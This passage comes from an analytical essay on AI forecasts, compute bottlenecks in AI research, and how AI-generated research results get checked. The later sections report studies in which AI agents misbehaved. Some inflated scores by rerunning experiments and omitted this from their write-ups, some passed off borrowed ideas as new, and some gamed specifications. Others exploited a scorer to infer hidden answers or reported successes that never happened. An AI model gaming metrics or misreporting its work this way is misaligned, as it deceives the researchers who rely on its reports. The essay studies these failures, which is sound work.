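which gives r ≈ 5.3. AI would have to prove more than five times as many conjectures each month as in the month before, and about 800,000 in December alone.

The available counts are far below this. OpenAI's October release had results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a lower success rate than the 45% in an earlier announcement, as Leech and colleagues note. In late November, the website Left to Solve, where people can set AI agents to work on open problems, listed 57,410 of them. If these were the last 1%, there would have been more than 5.7 million open problems in August. Many of the listed problems are minor, so the list is a poor measure of how much important mathematics remains.

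Naskręcki's prediction about famous problems was closer to correct than most people would have guessed a year earlier. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems were resolved in six months. The expectation that few people would understand the solutions has also held up well so far.

### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives a much fuller argument and sets a longer deadline. It predicts that AI could give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and could work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment. It would run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026, but in January 2026 his essay *The Adolescence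 of Technology* still put it at least a year or two away.

Amodei doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. He lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
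- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including trial regulations and their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects AI to work around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing cell experiments that replace tests on animals.

Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of biology's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a few people make most of them, often on modest budgets and years later than was possible. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool.

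These examples are all successes, so they can't show how many equally clever projects failed. The people who make several discoveries may also have better equipment and colleagues. In Jones's example, machines already account for a third of research spending. To make progress roughly ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people do, leaving people with about a third of all the work. If machines did the rest instantly, progress would be three times as fast by Amdahl's law alone, and moving the freed budget to the remaining tasks would triple the pace again. Amodei, by contrast, assumes that AI will do nearly all the tasks.

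The prediction depends heavily on how long it takes to turn a discovery into a treatment. Suppose AI raises the number of useful discoveries from one a year to ten, and each takes L years to reach patients. Ignoring earlier discoveries, the number of treatments after T years is

$$10\,(T-L)$$

for T greater than L. If L is one year, patients have 90 new treatments after ten years. If L is six, they have 40, and after five years they have none. Running more projects at once raises the rate but doesn't remove the wait.

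Amodei thinks a year could be enough. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so companies need large studies to detect any benefit, and he points out that regulators approved Covid vaccines in nine months. But the pandemic made those trials unusually fast, and patients with a slowly progressing disease must be observed for a long time however well the drug works. Rentosertib will need more than six years for Phases II and III.

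Amodei has since given shorter versions of the forecast. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that he expects AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that four diseases could stop being major unsolved challenges in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* notes that the original timeline depended on the arrival of powerful AI. A forecast with a 2036 deadline is easier to score than one whose timeline starts at an event people may not agree has happened. However, a company selling shares has a reason to promise cures, and Amodei's essay warned that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

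The number of major discoveries per year could be an earlier test than the number of cures. Mion reports one candidate, a molecular machine Claude found that may provide a new way to edit genes.

### Slow about tasks, fast about fields?

One hypothesis is that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI will master tasks but overestimate how quickly it will benefit whole fields. The table supports only part of this. Simon, Newell and Hinton were all too optimistic about tasks. The people who were too pessimistic about tasks all made their predictions after 2020, when AI was improving much faster. Nobody in the table was clearly too pessimistic about whole fields, and several expected too much too soon.

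Famous predictions are a biased sample. People repeat Hinton's remark because it was confident and wrong. AuntMinnie's *How soon will deep learning affect radiology?* describes a less famous forecast by Bradley Erickson, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic. He expected computers to do most diagnostic imaging within 15 to 20 years, but radiologists to take on a larger role in predicting disease and guiding treatment. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who wrote *Prediction Machines*, also expected people to keep several roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term.

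Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this bias because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2022, one tournament brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people who had predicted well in the past). By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups underestimated AI on tasks. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI achieved:

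| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

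This fits the hypothesis, because capturing carbon requires factories and passing a test doesn't. But the climate questions had nothing to do with AI, and four related tests are a small sample. Forecasters may simply have been too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about clean energy.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Such rules work well until a sudden change. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that half of all notable conjectures remain unsolved after about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one in 300 over six months, compared with the 32 in 100 that djbinder counted. The two lists differ, but not enough to explain a roughly 90-fold gap.

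Traders in a small play-money market did expect faster progress, but they still underestimated its pace. In the market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, they put the chance at 13% for 2027, and 2031 was the earliest year for which they put it above 50%. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. They include how many people in rich countries are in the labor force and how much of the US economy consists of software and information services. These questions will test forecasts about AI's wider effects more directly than the price of hydrogen.

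## Whether compute limits AI research as laboratories limit chemistry

Jones expects AI to have its largest effects in fields where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research looks like one of them because it needs no patients, reagents or furnaces, but it does need experiments that run on expensive chips, and the largest take months. If these experiments hold back AI research the way laboratory tests hold back chemistry, adding millions of automated researchers would speed it up only modestly.

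### From idea to large training run

A new method for training language models usually goes through five steps:

1. Researchers propose a change, such as a different arrangement of the network's layers.
2. They write the code and fix the bugs, or have AI agents do it.
3. They train several small models of different sizes, with and without the change.
4. They fit curves to the results and extrapolate to a large model.
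5. If the prediction is good, the company uses the change in a large training run, together with many others.

Thinking, coding and curve-fitting are digital work that AI can speed up. Training runs are digital too, but they occupy chips that nobody else can use while they run. A small run may take hours. The largest take three to four months, according to outside estimates used in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

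Extrapolation works because a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a fairly smooth curve as the compute C used in training grows:

$$\text{loss}(C) = E + B\,C^{-\beta}$$

In the scaling law L = E + B/C^β, L is a model's loss, C is the compute used to train it, and E is a floor that the loss can't get below however much compute is used. Researchers estimate E, B and β from small runs. If β is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with 20% less compute at several small model sizes, researchers have some reason to expect a similar saving in a large model.

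AI researchers can scale down their experiments more easily than chemists can. A company can do a thousand small training runs with the compute needed for one run a thousand times larger. Chemists can run a reaction in a smaller tube, but it takes just as long, and making it work in bulk can be a separate project. A company can also copy its code to another data center and start at once, whereas the Argonne search for battery solvents depended on the supply of chemicals.

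But some methods help much only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Researchers who tested it only in small models could easily discard it. They need experience with large runs to know how far to trust small ones, and large runs are the hardest for a company to repeat.

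### More researchers, same chips

Economists often describe output from two inputs with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. Here Y is the pace of progress, L is research labor (human or AI) and K is the compute available for experiments:

$$Y = \left(aL^r + (1-a)K^r\right)^{1/r}, \qquad \text{elasticity of substitution} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The weight a sets the relative importance of labor. The exponent r has the same role as θ in Jones's model, so an elasticity of 0.5, where r is −1, corresponds to Amdahl's law. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes

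$$Y = L^aK^{1-a}$$

The table shows what happens with a = 0.5 and compute fixed at 1, starting from a pace of 1.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

With ten times the labor, the rows differ by little more than a factor of two. With a thousand times the labor, one company would double its pace while another would go 266 times as fast. Companies that are only beginning to automate research therefore can't learn much about the later stages from their own experience.

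The formula also treats labor and compute as separate, but AI systems that do research run on chips too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes compute that does research labor from compute that runs experiments. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the two uses, whereas a chemist can think without using laboratory equipment.

### What companies' spending implies

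Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 and include headcount, wages, compute and chip rental prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers and a company responds by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

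This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that research labor could replace compute fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, rather than just compute. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

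The same data can yield both answers. Suppose, for example, that the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has produced a hundredfold change in compute per researcher, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the largest training runs also grew a hundredfold. An experiment the size of the largest runs now costs ten times as much as before, yet companies still run the same number per researcher, so the elasticity is 0.

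The data can't show which description is right, and they have other weaknesses. The companies don't publish how much compute they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which nearly guarantees the low estimate. They acknowledge that the low estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The high estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. An estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, though 0.89 is not clearly distinguishable from 1. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

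The choice matters a great deal for whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. In such an explosion, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Whitfill and Wu find that if compute and labor are complements, this can happen only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that implausible, because progress would then accelerate explosively even with a constant number of human researchers.

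### Can researchers get by with smaller experiments?

The usual argument for a compute bottleneck is that nobody can predict which training methods will succeed, so researchers have to test them. Once they have stopped wasting compute on badly designed tests, adding more researchers can't help much. The easy discoveries also run out, so each new one takes more tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, quotes a version of this argument by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI had no estimate for AI research, so it pointed to American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. That implies a ceiling of about five times today's pace, or six with Forethought's rounding.

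Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide. The studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while automation could multiply research labor by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. The sample is small, but if the guesses are roughly right, better judgment can get far more out of the same chips.

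Some experimental evidence supports this. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 chose and interpreted AI experiments at different levels of reasoning effort. In one version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. The model got more out of the same experimental compute when it thought more, which resembles the savings in self-driving laboratories.

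AI agents can also design experiments too poorly to benefit from better hardware. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight machine-learning projects on much faster chips, with a matched budget, and the agents' average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Those agents' weak point was planning. This is evidence only about the bottleneck in early 2026, since better agents could later be limited by their chips.

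Forethought's other main reply is that experiments come to need less compute. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments at that level. A skeptic would answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the best models, which keep growing. Forethought responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, and that algorithms have kept improving even though the supply of near-full-size experiments has been shrinking for a decade.

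Current growth rates fit the claim about supply. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold. The number of full-size runs that a year's new chips could support is therefore halving every year. If progress depended only on such runs, it should have slowed a great deal.

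It is less clear that the progress came from new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, but that changing some assumptions could shift an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the improvement may come from better training data. To separate the effects of data and training methods, Patel and Han trained small models on each combination of public data and public methods from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, so they would have missed most of the benefit of a method that works best at large scale.

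Growing compute may also have made improvements in algorithms look larger than they were. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations that would have needed 10^26 with 2025 methods, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. If the new methods save less at the smaller scale of the 2025 model, the gain there might be only 2.5 times. The lower figure is the relevant one when AI researchers multiply but hardware doesn't. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

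Forethought's best guess for r was between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace. Forethought expects this range to make little difference until research labor has grown by several orders of magnitude, but under the formula, 1,000 times the labor already produces a threefold gap, with a pace of about 10 times today's at r = −0.2 and 32 times at r = 0. Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

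Compute can also prevent an explosion without setting a hard ceiling. The test is whether doubling research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the resulting software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, enough for progress to accelerate. But effort includes experiments. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and stays fixed, doubling labor raises total effort by only

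$$2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$$

times, which divides the return to labor by three. Even the highest of those estimates would then fall to about 0.6, and progress would slow down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this correction and gets a return below 1. It suggests giving research teams randomly assigned compute budgets to see how much their output changes. That would be better evidence than more arithmetic with manufacturing data, and AI companies could do it now.

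### The fall in pretraining loss

Public records of discoveries miss what AI companies keep secret, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI released some of its internal measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should track how well their models predict text they have not seen, and use this to set shared safety standards. The measurement comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before the later training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th token that actually comes next, the loss over N tokens is

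$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean) therefore rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

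*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. More compute lowers the loss, but with diminishing returns, so the decline would have slowed if OpenAI had increased compute at a steady rate and changed nothing else. Unless the measurements are misleading, OpenAI must have increased compute faster, found better methods or data, or both.

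OpenAI says that the test sample behind its figures is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. It also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The slow trend before 2026 is therefore an early drop followed by a long plateau, and the factor of seven comes partly from comparing 2026 with a period in which OpenAI made little progress on pretraining.

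gw's explanation needs no contribution from AI researchers. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. If the company fixed its problems, applied those two years of mostly human work and then used the compute it had not been able to use before, the loss would drop sharply at about the right time. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

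The losses aren't enough to answer this question, because they don't measure how much compute went into each model, how many people worked on it or how much of the research AI did. All three were probably growing at the same time, and any one of them can make the curve steeper.

Pretraining losses also leave out much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve for Anthropic's models on December 4 with the same caveat. A day later, METR hypothesized that capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's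 losses because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI?

Staffing and compute records can help separate these causes. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR researchers examined some of Anthropic's internal data on models, staff and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and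 tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to check. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips for experiments. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to

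$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI doubles research labor and the company doubles experimental compute to match. Progress then doubles, but without the extra compute it would have risen by only 46%. On this view, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives. If the company bought the extra chips because of AI, one could still credit AI with the whole effect, but that would not help predict what happens when chips are scarce.

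Suppose, more favorably to AI, that experimental compute had stayed fixed and labor alone had doubled the pace of research. Under the two-input formula with equal weights, this would take 3.3 times as much labor at an elasticity of 2, 4 times at 1 and 5.4 times at 0.7. At 0.5, no amount of labor would quite be enough. Nobody can measure the labor of AI agents precisely enough to tell 4 from 5.4, so a doubling would be evidence against the most severe bottleneck but very little evidence about the others. Davidson (2026) reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument in *Updates from METR report*, where he thinks it still plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

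### Chips, power and elapsed time

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though the company redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Over longer periods, the supply of compute depends on things that AI can't copy, including chip plants full of specialized machines and data centers with land, cooling and connections to the power grid. AI may help design the plants and data centers, but construction crews still have to build them, so AI companies have to wait much as a chemist waits for a new laboratory.

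Large training runs also take time, even when chips are plentiful. A company that trains each new model for three or four months, and needs the result before starting the next, can complete only three or four generations a year. But a method that halves the compute a run needs can also halve its length on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds no direct evidence on how much such slow steps will hold back progress.

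More chips raise the maximum pace, which in the formula is proportional to compute. If a company's experimental compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, at the same rate as the computing power of the chips sold, the maximum pace would rise from 2 to 5.

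## Whether results in AI and alignment research can be checked cheaply

More chips let an AI company run more experiments, but someone still has to check which results are right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for science policy. AI research includes some of the easiest results in science to check and some of the hardest. Anyone with the right chips can rerun a training method and see whether it is faster, but there is no agreed test of whether a powerful model is safe.

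### Four kinds of result

The table runs from the cheapest results to check to the most expensive.

| Result | How researchers check it | Most similar case | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss or speed | Repeat the training and read off one number, in minutes to weeks | Weather forecasts | A team can repeat a run until it gets lucky |
| Benchmark score | Run the model on a fixed set of tasks | Laboratory tests of drugs | Developers can train a model for the test |
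| Explanation of why a method works | Run further experiments and ask specialists | Identifying the A-Lab's crystals | Researchers can remove one part of a method and train again |
| Claim that a system is safe | Combine many indirect tests | Late drug trials and record-breaking weather | A model may behave differently when someone is testing it |

Benchmarks, like laboratory tests of drugs, stand in for something harder to measure. A model can do well on test questions but badly at a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, and found that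 none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Explanations are harder to check because several may fit the same results, just as mixtures of known compounds fitted many of the A-Lab's X-ray patterns. But AI researchers can test an explanation more easily than chemists can. If they think one part of a method causes the gain, they can remove that part and see whether the gain disappears.

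Safety claims often concern failures too rare to appear in tests. If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day for a service with a million daily uses. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use.

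### When agents have a number to improve

AI agents do best on tasks whose results a computer can score. METR measures performance on such tasks with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers.

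Agents have been less successful at inventing methods. The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a training task with a single score and no internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best resembled published ones. People have made deeper contributions to such tasks. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of updating a network during training, which cut the time in one public contest by 21%.

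*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour on one chip) to invent a training method that beat a strong older one. The human reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method.

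By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Sol had also inflated its score by repeating runs. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and left out the repeats, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models had rerun nearly identical training and kept the best results, although both had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. It does so because scores vary randomly between runs. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points too high, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points too high. Repeating the winning method a few times corrects the error, but a reviewer has to know that this check is needed. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol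 omitted them. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes another case, in which three models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. Fable 5 did best at the task and also did the most specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its study, and their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So these models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. The study used only one reference method, so the percentages could be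 very different for another.

### When experts have to judge

Much AI research has no single number to improve, and the usual check is peer review, which is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

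Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data has drifted from the data a model is suited to. For each question, the agent had six days, chips for experiments and $3,000 of model use.

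Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Instead, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

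When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same faults. But they tested only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. That limit may have held Fable 5 back in Epoch AI's test too.

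Older models failed in more basic ways. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six agents, running on models from 2025, try to produce four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiments. In one, training kept hitting time limits, so the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. Agents also installed outdated software despite instructions, forgot earlier decisions, showed poor judgment in designing experiments and lacked specialist knowledge. They reported successes that had not happened, in one case after a test that used only a dummy reward signal.

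The fourth paper showed why one method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) doesn't work. It got into Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI as first author, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The human reviewer found the paper technically sound but limited in scope.

Epoch AI's agents exaggerated small gains, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues reported negative results honestly but gave up on better ideas too soon. One possible reason for the difference is that only Epoch AI's agents had a fixed metric to raise, though the models and tasks also differed.

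### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research ranges from work that is easy to score to work that has no score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can rely on little except argument.

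Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science and calls it empirical. An example would be testing whether a training method makes a model lie less. Arguing that the result will still hold for a far more capable model is mostly conceptual. He is more hopeful about automating empirical work, because people have a better record of judging it. One reply is that companies will make AI good at conceptual thinking anyway, because normal science requires it. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, Carlsmith agrees that normal science requires conceptual thinking, but points out that scientists can correct it with experiments.

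Anthropic has tested agents on empirical problems that have a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{best case} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

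The best case is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the best case were 80%, the strong model's accuracy would be 64.6% with the researchers' methods and 79.4% with the agents'.

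The gains only partly carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

The agents also found ways to cheat. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. Some changed one answer at a time and inferred the correct one when the score rose. On coding problems, agents wrote and ran their own tests instead of using the weak teacher. Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks.

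*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used stronger safeguards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and telling users what they want to hear. For each problem, the score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

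These gains held up better. The top method for each problem improved results on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also helped in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI invents situations to provoke bad behavior. Methods that agents had developed on only one benchmark, rather than several, did not generalize.

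Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers addressed. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The methods that improved safety may have reduced other abilities. Each method had to pass a check for lost abilities, but the check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if the methods were harmless and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The true chance is higher because the tests shared prompts and some shared a model, but some loss of ability still seems likely.

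In the test closest to real use, the agent worked on a model more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Unlike in the tests on smaller models, the agent was optimizing for the audit itself, so this score is weaker evidence than the smaller models' audits.

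Researchers already knew how to measure progress on all ten problems. Agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. A score can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing, and even Lean will accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem.

### Whether AI can check AI

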